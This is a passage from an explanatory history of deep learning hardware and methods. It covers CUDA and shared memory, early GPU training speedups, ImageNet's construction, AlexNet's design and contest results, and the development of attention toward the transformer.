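The digit layer with 100 neurons and 64 images shows why shared memory matters. Suppose each of the 6,400 weighted sums has its own thread, and each block holds the threads for 10 neurons and 16 images. A block then has 160 threads, each of which needs 784 weights and 784 pixel values. If every thread fetched its own numbers from global memory, the block would read 250,880 of them. But the threads need only 10 different sets of weights and 16 different images, or 20,384 numbers. Loading these into shared memory a slice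 at a time cuts the block's reads from global memory to about one-twelfth.

Pixels in a shader program could not exchange intermediate results. CUDA let threads do so, and programmers no longer had to pack data into textures, draw rectangles, or spread a sum over several passes. They still had to decide which numbers to keep in which memory, and a careless choice could waste most of the chip's speed.

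Once CUDA was available, Jung returned to text detection with two colleagues. In *Neural Network Implementation using CUDA and OpenMP*, Jang, Park and Jung (2008) objected that shaders required programmers to master graphics languages. CUDA solved that problem, but the CPU still had to prepare the data for the graphics card, which left the card idle much of the time. When they spread this preparation over several CPU cores, the whole system ran about four times faster than with the graphics card alone.

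### What CUDA cost Nvidia

Wall Street "reacted with dismay" to CUDA because few customers had asked for a supercomputer in their gaming card, according to Steven Witt in the *New Yorker*, quoted by Understanding AI. Ben Gilbert, who co-hosts a podcast about technology companies, said that Nvidia was spending "many billions" on a small academic market. By the end of 2008 Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70%, although most shares fell sharply that year during the financial crisis. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years, and board members worried that the low share price would attract a hostile buyer.

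Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, hoped that scientists would use CUDA for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration. He wasn't thinking about neural networks in particular, but his decision to build CUDA into gaming cards helped neural network researchers a great deal, since they could buy the cards at gamers' prices and often had them in their computers already.

### Forty-five million parameters on one card

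Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford were among the first to use CUDA to train much larger networks. They worked with deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabeled examples, one layer at a time. The published networks they found had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, and they wanted to train one with 100 million.

Training was difficult to spread over many computers because it adjusts the weights after every small batch of examples, and each adjustment depends on the one before. The computers would have had to exchange weights constantly. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) instead ran the arithmetic within each adjustment in parallel on a single GTX 280 graphics card.

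They found that moving data could easily take longer than calculating with it. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and by their measurement only 0.5% of that time went on arithmetic. The rest went on moving the matrices between the computer's main memory and the card. Grouping 25 multiplications and transferring their data together could raise the share of arithmetic to as much as 25%.

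The figure of 0.5% can't be right, however. The multiplication requires 2 billion operations, and the GTX 280 could do at most about 930 billion per second, so the arithmetic alone must have taken at least 2 milliseconds, or about 10% of the total. The error probably arose because CUDA returns control to the main program before the card has finished, so a simple timer stops too early. The main point still holds, since arithmetic could still have been a small part of the total time.

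Like Steinkraus and his colleagues, Raina's group therefore kept all the weights on the card during training and sent over the examples in large, infrequent batches. The table shows how long their program took to train a single layer on a million examples. The processor had two 3.16 GHz cores and ran a fast matrix library.

| Weights in the layer | Processor, two cores | GTX 280 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
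| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9× |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2× |
| 36.9 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0× |
| 45.1 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6× |

Raina's group considered tens of millions of examples ideal for a layer of 45 million weights, but training on that many would have taken the processor weeks or months. The group also trained a network with four hidden layers and 96 million parameters, in which each neuron received input from only part of the image. This took about a day instead of several weeks. The speedup for such networks was only about tenfold because they involve many small matrices instead of a few large ones. All these experiments measured speed and did not test whether the larger networks had learned anything more useful.

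Raina and his colleagues attributed the higher speedups to large matrices making better use of a graphics chip. Their timings suggest that this mattered less than the processor's loss of efficiency on large networks. Between the second and third rows of the table, the number of weights grows about ninefold, while the running time grows 7.5-fold on the graphics chip and 31-fold on the processor. The chip therefore became only slightly more efficient. If the processor had kept the speed it had with 4.2 million weights, it would have taken about nine hours on the largest layer, and the speedup would have been about 19 instead of 72.6.

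### Convolutional networks on larger images

The time needed to train on larger images had stopped LeCun's digit readers from growing. Dominik Scherer and Sven Behnke at the University of Bonn took up this problem in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (2009), using a GTX 285, a slightly faster version of the same card. They gave each training image its own block of threads. Shared memory could hold only a small strip of an image, so the program moved the strip down two rows at a time and used each pixel 128 times before replacing it.

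One of their largest networks read images of 512 by 512 pixels. A training step took 34 milliseconds per image on the graphics card and 3.75 seconds on the CPU. At those speeds, one pass through a million images would take nine and a half hours on the card and 43 days on the CPU. The card was 95 to 115 times faster for all the networks they tried, as long as it processed enough images at once. The speedup was highest when the number of images was a multiple of 30, because the card had 30 multiprocessors and a 31st image had to wait for one of them to finish.

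To test accuracy, they trained a network on NORB, a collection of photographs of toys, and it misclassified 8.6% of the test images. They left trying the method on large collections of high-resolution photographs for future work.

### Plain backpropagation with bigger networks

Dan Cireşan and his colleagues at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, asked whether neural networks needed new methods. By 2010 the best results on MNIST came from convolutional networks, some of them first trained layer by layer without labels. Few people expected much from plain networks with many layers. Backpropagation works backward from the output, multiplying the error signal by a slope and a weight at each layer, and the signal often shrinks so much that the early layers hardly learn. The group wanted to know whether this made deep networks impossible to train or only slow.

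In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used a GTX 280 to train five networks in which every neuron received input from every neuron in the previous layer. They trained them with ordinary backpropagation and slowly decreased the learning rate (the size of the adjustments).

Before each pass through the 60,000 training images of digits, the program randomly distorted every image by rotating or slanting it, stretching it, and bending it in a way that imitates an unsteady hand. The network therefore almost never received exactly the same image twice, which kept it from memorizing the training set. The program used smaller rotations for the digits 1 and 7 because they look so alike.

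| Neurons in each hidden layer | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error | Lowest test error at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% | 0.44% |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% | 0.40% |
| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% | 0.32% |
| Nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% | 0.43% |

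The group chose the version of each network that did best on the undistorted training images, then measured its error on the test set. The last column instead shows the lowest test error each network reached at any point in training. Those figures are too optimistic to compare with other work because they were selected using the test results.

The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, and its second guess was right for 30 of them. The previous record was 39 errors. A difference of four errors could easily be luck, so the result is stronger evidence that a plain network could match the most sophisticated methods than that it could beat them. The group had also asked about depth, and even the network with nine hidden layers learned well.

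The table provides some evidence that larger networks do better. Errors fall from 49 for the smallest network to 35 for the largest, with the same method and kinds of distortion. But the larger networks also had more layers and trained for longer, so the table doesn't show which of these differences reduced the errors. Depth alone was clearly not enough, since the nine-layer network made slightly more errors than the four-layer one, despite having more weights and training for longer.

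All five networks trained with distortions, so the table doesn't show how much the distortions contributed. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) gives a rough idea. It reports results for a plain network with a single hidden layer of 800 neurons, whose error was 1.6% on the original images, 1.1% with simple distortions such as rotation, and 0.7% with elastic ones. Distortions thus removed about 90 errors per 10,000 digits without a large network. The largest network in Lugano made 35 fewer errors than this one. The two groups differed in other ways too, but the distortions probably mattered at least as much as size.

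Cireşan and his colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their experiment supports the narrower claim that faster hardware made it practical to train a large network with a recent advance in software, the bending of the images. Without that technique, then only seven years old, a network with 12 million weights would probably have memorized much of the training set. But it also made training longer, because a network that keeps receiving new images can go on improving for days. The group estimated that the card trained networks 40 times faster than a processor, so at the processor's speed the best network would have taken about six months instead of almost five days.

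The same group soon applied the approach to convolutional networks. In *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Ciresan, Meier and colleagues (2011) tested these networks on photographs of objects as well as digits.

### How much faster the cards really were

A speedup depends as much on the CPU program it is measured against as on the graphics card. Researchers often spent weeks tuning their graphics code and compared it with a simple program that used one CPU core. Like the two Microsoft papers, *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors* (Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer, 2008) allows a comparison with both ordinary and better CPU code.

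| Work | Speedup over ordinary processor code | Speedup over better processor code |
|---|---|---|
| Steinkraus and colleagues, largest network | 3.3× | 1.5× |
| Chellapilla and colleagues | 3.1× to 4.1× | about 1.3× to 1.4× |
| Catanzaro and colleagues, classification | 81× to 138× | 5× to 24× |

The first two figures in the last column come from dividing the published speedups, and the second assumes that the ends of the two published ranges belong to the same networks. Before CUDA, then, a graphics card was barely worth the effort for someone who already had a good matrix library. For the largest of the early networks, the card saved about a third of the training time.

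The cards of 2008 and 2009 had a much larger advantage over processors, but still well below a hundredfold. Scherer and Behnke compared their card with a program that used one core of a four-core Intel processor. The card could do at most 1,063 billion operations per second. The processor's four cores, each completing up to eight operations per cycle at 2.93 GHz, could do about 94 billion. On arithmetic alone the card was about 11 times as fast, so a speedup of more than 100 means the processor program left most of the processor's capacity unused. The same applies to the speedups of 125 to 156 that Alex Krizhevsky, then a student in Toronto, measured for his first convolution program (*Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, 2009).

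The same calculation for Raina's equipment gives a ratio of about 18, close to the 16-fold speedup his group measured with 4.2 million weights, where the CPU still ran efficiently. The hardware advantage in these years was thus roughly 10 to 20-fold, and the higher reported speedups also reflect inefficient CPU programs.

The higher figures could still be the relevant ones for a researcher choosing how to run an experiment, because getting full speed from a processor also took specialized programming. Cireşan's group considered it "not easy" to split their training over several cores. Even at full speed, by the same arithmetic, their four-core processor would have needed about seven weeks to train the best network, which the card trained in five days.

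## AlexNet and the ImageNet contest, 2011 to 2012

LeCun's networks had stayed small because computers were too slow and labeled pictures were scarce. Graphics cards solved the first problem, but most object recognition datasets still held no more than tens of thousands of images.

### How Li's group built ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li wanted an image dataset with every kind of object that people commonly encounter, which one estimate put at about 30,000, according to Understanding AI. She took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, with "husky" under "working dog" and "working dog" under "dog". A mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far", and many colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the time would benefit from so many pictures.

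Deng, Dong and colleagues (*ImageNet*, 2009) collected images by sending each category's name, and its translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, to several search engines. This gave them more than 10,000 candidates per category, but only about one in ten showed the right thing, so people had to check them all. Li first planned to hire Princeton students, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that the work would take more than 18 years. Using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to about two years. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part.

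The workers marked which candidate pictures matched a category's definition. Because they made mistakes and some categories were harder than others, several people voted on each picture. At least ten people first voted on a sample from each category, and the group used those votes to estimate how likely a picture was to match, given its "yes" and "no" votes. A picture with two "yes" votes and no "no" votes had a 97% chance of showing a cat, but only an 83% chance of showing a Burmese cat. The group then collected votes on each remaining picture until the probability passed a set threshold. When other people checked 80 randomly chosen categories, 99.7% of the pictures were right.

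By 2009 the collection had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. It later grew to 14 million images in almost 22,000 categories. The main computer vision conference accepted the paper in 2009, but only for a poster session, where authors stand beside a printed summary of their work and answer questions.

### The contests of 2010 and 2011

To attract more interest, Li's group turned part of ImageNet into an annual contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. Teams received about 1.2 million labeled training images in 1,000 categories and had to label at least 100,000 new ones. Each image had one official label, even if it showed several things, so a program could be marked wrong for answering "apple" when the image showed a strawberry and an apple. The organizers therefore allowed five guesses per image. The top-5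 error is the share of images for which none of the five guesses matches the label. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

The winners in both years took the same general approach, using features researchers had designed by hand. The most common, SIFT, describes a small patch of an image by the directions of the edges in it. A second step combined the descriptions of many patches into one list of numbers for the whole image. Support vector machines then learned from the labels to tell each category from the rest. Oxford University's 2012 entry, which worked this way, joined two lists of about 135,000 numbers for each image, one from SIFT and one from colors, according to ImageNet's results page.

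Eleven teams entered in 2010, and a group led by the electronics company NEC won with an error of 28.2%. Only four teams entered in 2011, when a group from Xerox won with 25.8%. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was "too much for most algorithms to handle".

### DanNet and cuda-convnet

Neural networks were already winning smaller contests. Dan Cireşan's group in Lugano had moved from plain networks to convolutional ones, now known as DanNet. The group trained them on graphics cards that included the GTX 580, the same model Krizhevsky would use for AlexNet. DanNet won four contests between May 2011 and September 2012, on Chinese characters, traffic signs and microscope images, though Hsu dates all four to 2011. On the traffic signs it made fewer errors than people did. DanNet combined convolution, backpropagation and fast graphics cards before AlexNet did, but on much smaller datasets,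 and Hsu writes that its wins did not change the wider field.

The same group studied another technique that AlexNet would use, averaging the outputs of several networks. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, first trained seven small networks on the same MNIST digits, with different random starting weights. Their error rates ranged from 1.72% to 1.91%, and averaging them gave 1.70%, barely better than the best network. The group then stretched or squeezed the digits to a different width for six of the networks, and distorted the training images at random. The individual error rates fell to between 0.59% and 0.78%, and averaging gave 0.43%. Averaging helps most when the networks make different mistakes, because the correct outputs can then outweigh the wrong one.

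In Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky was working with CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten categories. In August 2010 the best published method misclassified 25.5% of its test images. Krizhevsky wrote cuda-convnet, a program for training convolutional networks with CUDA, and by 2012 one of his four-layer networks had reduced the error to 11%. AlexNet's images have 49 times as many pixels, so CIFAR-10 was a quick way to test design choices before a full training run, which took days. Ilya Sutskever persuaded him in 2011 to try the program on ImageNet, and Krizhevsky extended it to use more than one GPU.

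### AlexNet's layers

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with eight layers of weights. Its input is a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, with no hand-designed features. The parameter counts in the table follow from the layer sizes in the paper.

| Layer | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
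| 1, convolutional | 96 filters of 11 × 11 | 35,000 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 filters of 5 × 5 | 307,000 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 | 885,000 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 | 664,000 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 filters of 3 × 3 | 443,000 |
| 6, fully connected | 4,096 neurons | 37.8 million |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 neurons | 16.8 million |
| 8, output | 1,000 neurons | 4.1 million |

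As in LeCun's digit readers, each filter in AlexNet's convolutional layers applies the same weights at many positions. These layers do about 92% of the network's multiplications because they use each weight hundreds or thousands of times per image. The three fully connected layers, which don't share weights, hold 96% of the roughly 60 million parameters.

After the first, second and fifth layers, a pooling step shrinks the result by keeping only the largest output in each 3 by 3 neighborhood. The output layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

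*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* leaves some details of the network unclear. The 2012 version lists 253,440 neurons in the first layer, which the 2017 reprint corrects to 290,400. Filters 11 pixels wide that move four pixels at a time also don't fit exactly into an image 224 pixels wide, so anyone who rebuilds the network from the paper has to guess how Krizhevsky handled the edges. Hsu notes that many programs named AlexNet on the internet are such reconstructions.

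The Computer History Museum released Krizhevsky's original 2012 code in March 2025, after five years of work with Google. Google owned the code because it had bought the three researchers' company. Readers can now check such details directly in the code. The source folder is only about 200 kilobytes, according to Jikguard's *AlexNet, the AI model that started it all, released in source code*.

### Two cards, six days

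Each GTX 580 had three gigabytes of memory, too little to train the whole network, so Krizhevsky split each layer evenly between two cards. Moving data between the cards takes time, so they exchanged it only at certain layers. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers received input only from the half of the previous layer on their own card. The third layer and the fully connected layers received input from both cards.

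As a side effect of this arrangement, the first-layer filters on the two cards specialized in every training run, although nobody had programmed them to. Those on one card came to respond mostly to edges and patterns regardless of color, and those on the other mostly to color.

Training took five to six days, with about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images in batches of 128, at about 230 images per second. The researchers lowered the learning rate by hand three times, dividing it by ten whenever the error on a separate validation set stopped falling.

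### Preventing memorization

With 60 million parameters, memorization was a serious risk, and the group used two main techniques against it.

The first was to vary the images. The program shrank each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a random 224 by 224 square, and flipped it left to right half the time. This gives 2,048 versions of each image, though they are far less useful than 2,048 different photographs because they are nearly identical. The program also shifted the colors at random to imitate changes in lighting. The CPU prepared these images while the graphics cards trained on the previous batch, so this added no training time. According to the paper, without the random cropping the group would have had to use a much smaller network to limit memorization.

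The second technique was dropout, which Hinton's group had introduced a few months earlier. For each training image, the program sets the output of every neuron in layers 6 and 7 to zero with a probability of one-half. A different random half of these neurons is missing each time, so a neuron can't depend on particular other neurons and has to be useful in many combinations. After training, the network uses all the neurons but halves their outputs to keep the totals at the same level. Krizhevsky and his colleagues saw dropout as a substitute for training many networks and averaging them that required less computation. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. The network overfitted substantially without it, but they gave no error rate for that comparison.

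### The paper's own tests

Krizhevsky's group ranked the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as the most important of the network's unusual features. Earlier networks mostly used one of two S-shaped functions, the sigmoid or tanh. Both flatten out for large inputs. At an input of 3, the slope of tanh is only about 0.01, so backpropagation passes back almost no error signal and the weights barely change. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for any positive input.

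To test this, the group trained two four-layer networks on CIFAR-10, one with ReLUs and one with tanh, and chose the best learning rate for each. The ReLU network reached a training error of 25% six times faster. The test measured training speed on small images, not final accuracy, and according to the paper, the size of the effect varies with the network's design. Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting and retraining AlexNet. If tanh had slowed it by the same factor, each training run would have taken about a month instead of less than a week.

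The group also measured how several other choices affected the error on ImageNet. Top-1 error counts only the network's first guess.

| Change | Effect on top-1 error (points) | Effect on top-5 error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two cards, with twice as many filters in the first four layers | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| Scaling down a neuron's output when neighboring filters respond strongly | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| Letting the pooling neighborhoods overlap | −0.4 | −0.3 |
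| Random color shifts in training | more than −1 | not reported |
| Averaging the answers for ten crops of each test image | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| Removing one of the middle convolutional layers | about +2 | not reported |

Krizhevsky and his colleagues concluded from the last row that depth "really is important". Removing a layer took away very few parameters, which supports their view that accuracy fell because the network lost a processing step, not because it was smaller. But they did not report a shallower network with wider layers to compensate, so the test shows only that this design needed all its layers.

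### 15.3% against 26.2%

The Toronto team entered the 2012 contest under the name SuperVision. Its best entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, and the paper gives enough detail to separate the contributions.

| Entry or variant | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Tokyo's best entry | 26.2% |
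| One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| Average of five similar networks | 16.4% |
| The same five plus two trained first on all of ImageNet | 15.3% |

A single network accounts for 8.0 points of the 10.9-point difference between AlexNet's error and the Tokyo team's. Averaging five networks adds 1.8 points, and including two more adds 1.1. Those two had an extra convolutional layer and had first trained on 15 million images in 22,000 categories, far more than the contest supplied. Some histories give AlexNet's error as 16.4%, which excludes this extra data, and others as 15.3%, which includes it. The fairest comparison with Tokyo is 16.4% against 26.2%, since the Tokyo team also combined several classifiers and used only the supplied images.

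The gap was too large to be luck. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in each team's error rate by repeatedly drawing random samples from the 100,000 test images. The 99.9% ranges were 16.0% to 16.8% for Toronto and 25.7% to 26.7% for Tokyo. ImageNet's analysis of the contest also found that Toronto's team, SuperVision, did better than Tokyo's in nearly all categories, so its lead did not come from a few easy ones.

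Tuning to the test set is not a good explanation for the lead either. The group did most of its experiments on the 2010 contest, whose test labels were public, and reached an error rate of 17.0%, against 25.7% for the best published method. The organizers kept the 2012 test labels secret, yet a single network's lead that year was almost as large.

The older methods seem to have stopped improving. The best entries from Tokyo, Oxford and a joint team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA had error rates of 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%. None matched the winning score from 2011, but the 2012 contest was probably harder. The organizers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, which are hard to tell apart, and the Xerox team did worse than the year before even though it reported improving its method through better training. All these teams had the same 1.2 million training images as Toronto, so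 the large dataset alone was not enough.

AlexNet was still far from reliable. Even the seven networks together got their first guess wrong on 36.7% of the validation images.

### What was new and what was only larger

AlexNet was much larger than LeCun's digit readers but took its basic design from them: convolutional layers with shared weights, pooling, fully connected layers at the end, and training by backpropagation.

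| | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per original image | 784 | 150,528 | 192 |
| Categories | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million | 20 |
| Parameters | 60,000 | 60 million | 1,000 |
| Training time | 2 to 3 days | 5 to 6 days | about 2 |

The number of parameters grew 50 times as much as the number of training images, which made memorization a much greater danger than it had been for LeNet-5. Dropout addressed this danger, while ReLUs and splitting the network between two cards addressed the time and memory needed for training. AlexNet's most important additions were therefore mainly ways to make a larger network of the old kind workable. Several of them existed before 2012. Vinod Nair and Hinton had published on ReLUs in 2010, and researchers had been distorting training images since the 1990s.

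A single AlexNet's top-5 error was 8 points lower than Tokyo's, and the improvements that the paper measured one at a time are too small to explain most of that lead. Scaling the outputs, for instance, reduced the error by 1.2 points, and overlapping pooling reduced it by 0.3. Most of the lead must come from the basic design combined with its size, the training data and dropout. The paper does not show how much each contributed, since it reports no version trained on far fewer images and no error rate without dropout. In the 2017 reprint, the three researchers called ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient".

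### The contest after 2012

Other teams adopted the approach within a year. Twenty-four teams entered in 2013, more than in the first three years combined, and the vast majority used convolutional networks. The table gives the winning classification errors. The figures up to 2014 are from Russakovsky and colleagues and cover only entries that used the supplied training images. The last two are from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

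| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on the same task. The organizers ended the classification contest after 2017 because they could no longer learn much from it about which methods were better.

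## From attention on one GPU to the transformer and GPT, 2014 to 2018

AlexNet always took 150,528 numbers as input, but sentences vary in length, and a translation often differs from the original in word count and order. Researchers developed attention, and then the transformer, for translation. Within a year of the transformer's publication, others had turned it into a program that predicts text of any kind.

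### One list of numbers for any sentence

In early 2014 the best translation programs were phrase-based. They stored huge tables of short phrases with their translations, and used separate statistics to arrange the phrases into a plausible sentence. Moses, an open-source phrase-based program, was a common baseline. Several groups wanted to replace these tables and statistics with a single neural network made of two recurrent parts. The encoder turned the source sentence into a list of numbers, and the decoder used that list to produce the translation one word at a time.

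The list was the same length for a five-word sentence as for a fifty-word one. In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) examined how such networks handle different sentences. They translated English into French with a network whose list held 1,000 numbers, and measured quality with BLEU, the usual automatic score for translation.

BLEU compares a program's output with a human translation. It calculates the share of the output's single words that also appear in the human version, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root. Suppose the human translation is "the cat sat on the mat" and the program produces "the cat sat on a mat". The shares are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3. Their product is 0.083 and its fourth root is 0.54, so the score is 54 out of 100. BLEU also penalizes output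 that is too short. Researchers normally add up the counts over a whole test set. A good translation that uses different words gets little credit, so even excellent translations score well below 100.

The Montreal network scored 13.9 and Moses 33.3. Part of the gap arose because the network could handle only the 30,000 most frequent words in each language. On sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words, the scores were much closer, at 27.0 and 35.4. But the network's translations got worse quickly as sentences grew longer. It translated a long sentence about keeping marijuana shops away from schools as one about balancing children's rights within "une entreprise de collecte de sang", a blood-collection company.

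Cho and colleagues suspected that a fixed-length list of numbers was too small to hold a long sentence, so the network kept some topics and lost others. Their experiment could not confirm this, because they had trained the network only on sentences of up to 30 words, and that lack of training could also explain why it did poorly on longer ones.

### How attention works

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2015), three of the same researchers, soon tested a remedy in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, first released in 2014. They kept a separate list of numbers for every word of the source sentence. Two recurrent networks read the sentence in opposite directions and each contributed 1,000 numbers per word, so each list described a word together with what came before and after it.

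The decoder then repeats four steps for each word of the translation:

1. A small feed-forward network compares the decoder's current state with each source word's list and gives each source word a score.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.
3. The decoder multiplies each source word's list by its weight and adds up the results.
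4. It uses this weighted average, its current state and the previous word of the translation to choose the next word.

Suppose the source is "the black cat", the decoder has already produced "le", and each word's list has only two numbers. The table shows made-up scores for the next two French words, "chat" (cat) and "noir" (black).

| Source word | Its list | Score for "chat" | Weight | Score for "noir" | Weight |
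|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.042 |
| black | (2, 0) | 1 | 0.114 | 3 | 0.844 |
| cat | (4, 3) | 3 | 0.844 | 1 | 0.114 |

For "chat", the powers of *e* are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each power by the total gives the weights. The weighted average is 0.042 × (0, 1) + 0.114 × (2, 0) + 0.844 × (4, 3) = (3.60, 2.57), close to the list for "cat". For "noir", the weights change and the average becomes (2.14, 0.38), close to the list for "black". The decoder can thus put the French words in a different order from the English ones.

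The network learns which words correspond from pairs of translated sentences alone. A small change in a score causes a small change in the average, so backpropagation can train the scoring network along with the rest of the model. When Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights, they could see the network reverse the order of "European Economic Area" to write "zone économique européenne".

Soydaner (2022), in *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks*, traces the general idea of attention to vision research in the late 1980s, when researchers first built networks that concentrate on part of an image. In 2013 Alex Graves used a similar weighting to generate handwriting, but its focus could move only forward along the text, which would seriously limit it in translation.

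### Translation with and without attention

The Montreal group trained networks with and without attention, first on sentences of up to 30 words and then on sentences of up to 50. Each run took about 110 hours on a single graphics card. They also trained one attention network for 252 hours.

| System | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, no unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| No attention, up to 30 words | 13.9 | 24.2 |
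| Attention, up to 30 words | 21.5 | 31.4 |
| No attention, up to 50 words | 17.8 | 26.7 |
| Attention, up to 50 words | 26.8 | 34.2 |
| Attention, up to 50 words, longer training | 28.5 | 36.2 |
| Moses | 33.3 | 35.6 |

Adding attention raised the score by 7.6 points in the first pair and 8.9 in the second. Training on longer sentences helped less, and the attention network trained on short sentences beat the plain network trained on longer ones. Without attention, quality fell steeply as sentences got longer, but the attention network trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no such drop, even on sentences of 50 words or more.

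The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the attention networks also had a second encoder that read the sentence backward. But attention made each training step slower, which favored the plain networks. In the same time, the attention network trained on longer sentences completed fewer than half as many steps as its plain counterpart.

One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The plain network translated this phrase into French that meant "based on his state of health". The attention network translated the whole sentence correctly.

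Moses was still ahead on ordinary text. The best attention network matched it only on sentences without unknown words, although Moses also used an extra 418 million words of text in one language. Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledged that Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le had come close to phrase-based systems that same year without attention, using LSTMs and a fixed-length list. The Montreal experiment showed that attention made a large difference to networks small enough to train on one card in five days.

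### Comparing sentences without word order

The Montreal system added attention to recurrent networks, which still had to read the sentence one word at a time. In *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, Parikh, Täckström and two colleagues at Google (2016) tested whether a language task needed the recurrent part at all. They used SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, a program has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

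Their network starts with a list of numbers for each word, taken from an existing collection, and works in three steps:

1. **Attend:** for each word in one sentence, compute a weighted average of the words in the other. "Sleep" in one sentence might get an average close to "awake" in the other.
2. **Compare:** feed each word and its average into a small feed-forward network, which produces a list of numbers describing how they relate.
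3. **Aggregate:** add up these lists for each sentence, and let a final network choose among the three answers.

Addition gives the same result in any order, so shuffling the words of either sentence would not change the answer.

| Method | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 252,000 | 83.5% |
| Matching LSTM | 1.9 million | 86.1% |
| LSTM with attention inside each sentence | 3.4 million | 86.3% |
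| Attention without word order | 382,000 | 86.3% |
| The same, plus attention within each sentence | 582,000 | 86.8% |

The basic version matched the best earlier result with about one-ninth as many parameters, not counting the word lists. The group ran each setting on one machine. The extra half point in the last row amounts to about 50 of the 9,824 test pairs and could be luck, so the experiment is stronger evidence that recurrence was unnecessary on this test than that attention was better.

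The network made mistakes when word order mattered. Given "The horses pull the carriage, holding people and a dog, through the rain", it concluded that horses were riding in a carriage pulled by a dog. Two competing recurrent networks got this right, but all three failed to distinguish a band playing while fans watch from a band watching the fans play. SNLI probably contains few sentence pairs in which word order decides the answer, and Parikh and colleagues limited their conclusion to this task.

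The version in the last row combined each word with information from other words in its own sentence, an operation now called self-attention. It also used the distance between words, which gave it minimal information about word order. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the four, then proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention in translation, where word order is essential.

### Queries, keys and values

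The transformer that came out of this proposal has an encoder and a decoder, like the earlier translators. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of 512 numbers for each token. The following steps describe self-attention in the encoder, using the sizes of the basic model in Vaswani and colleagues' paper.

The network multiplies each token's list by three different weight matrices. This gives three shorter lists of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search request, the key like a label that other tokens' queries can match, and the value contains the information to pass on. To update one token, the network takes its query and computes the dot product with every token's key, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Softmax turns these scores into weights, and the result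 is the weighted average of the values. Stacking all the queries, keys and values into matrices Q, K and V lets the chip do this for every token at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Kᵀ is the key matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key, here 64. The Montreal system had used a small neural network to score each pair of words. Dot products are much faster because a single matrix multiplication, QKᵀ, computes all the scores.

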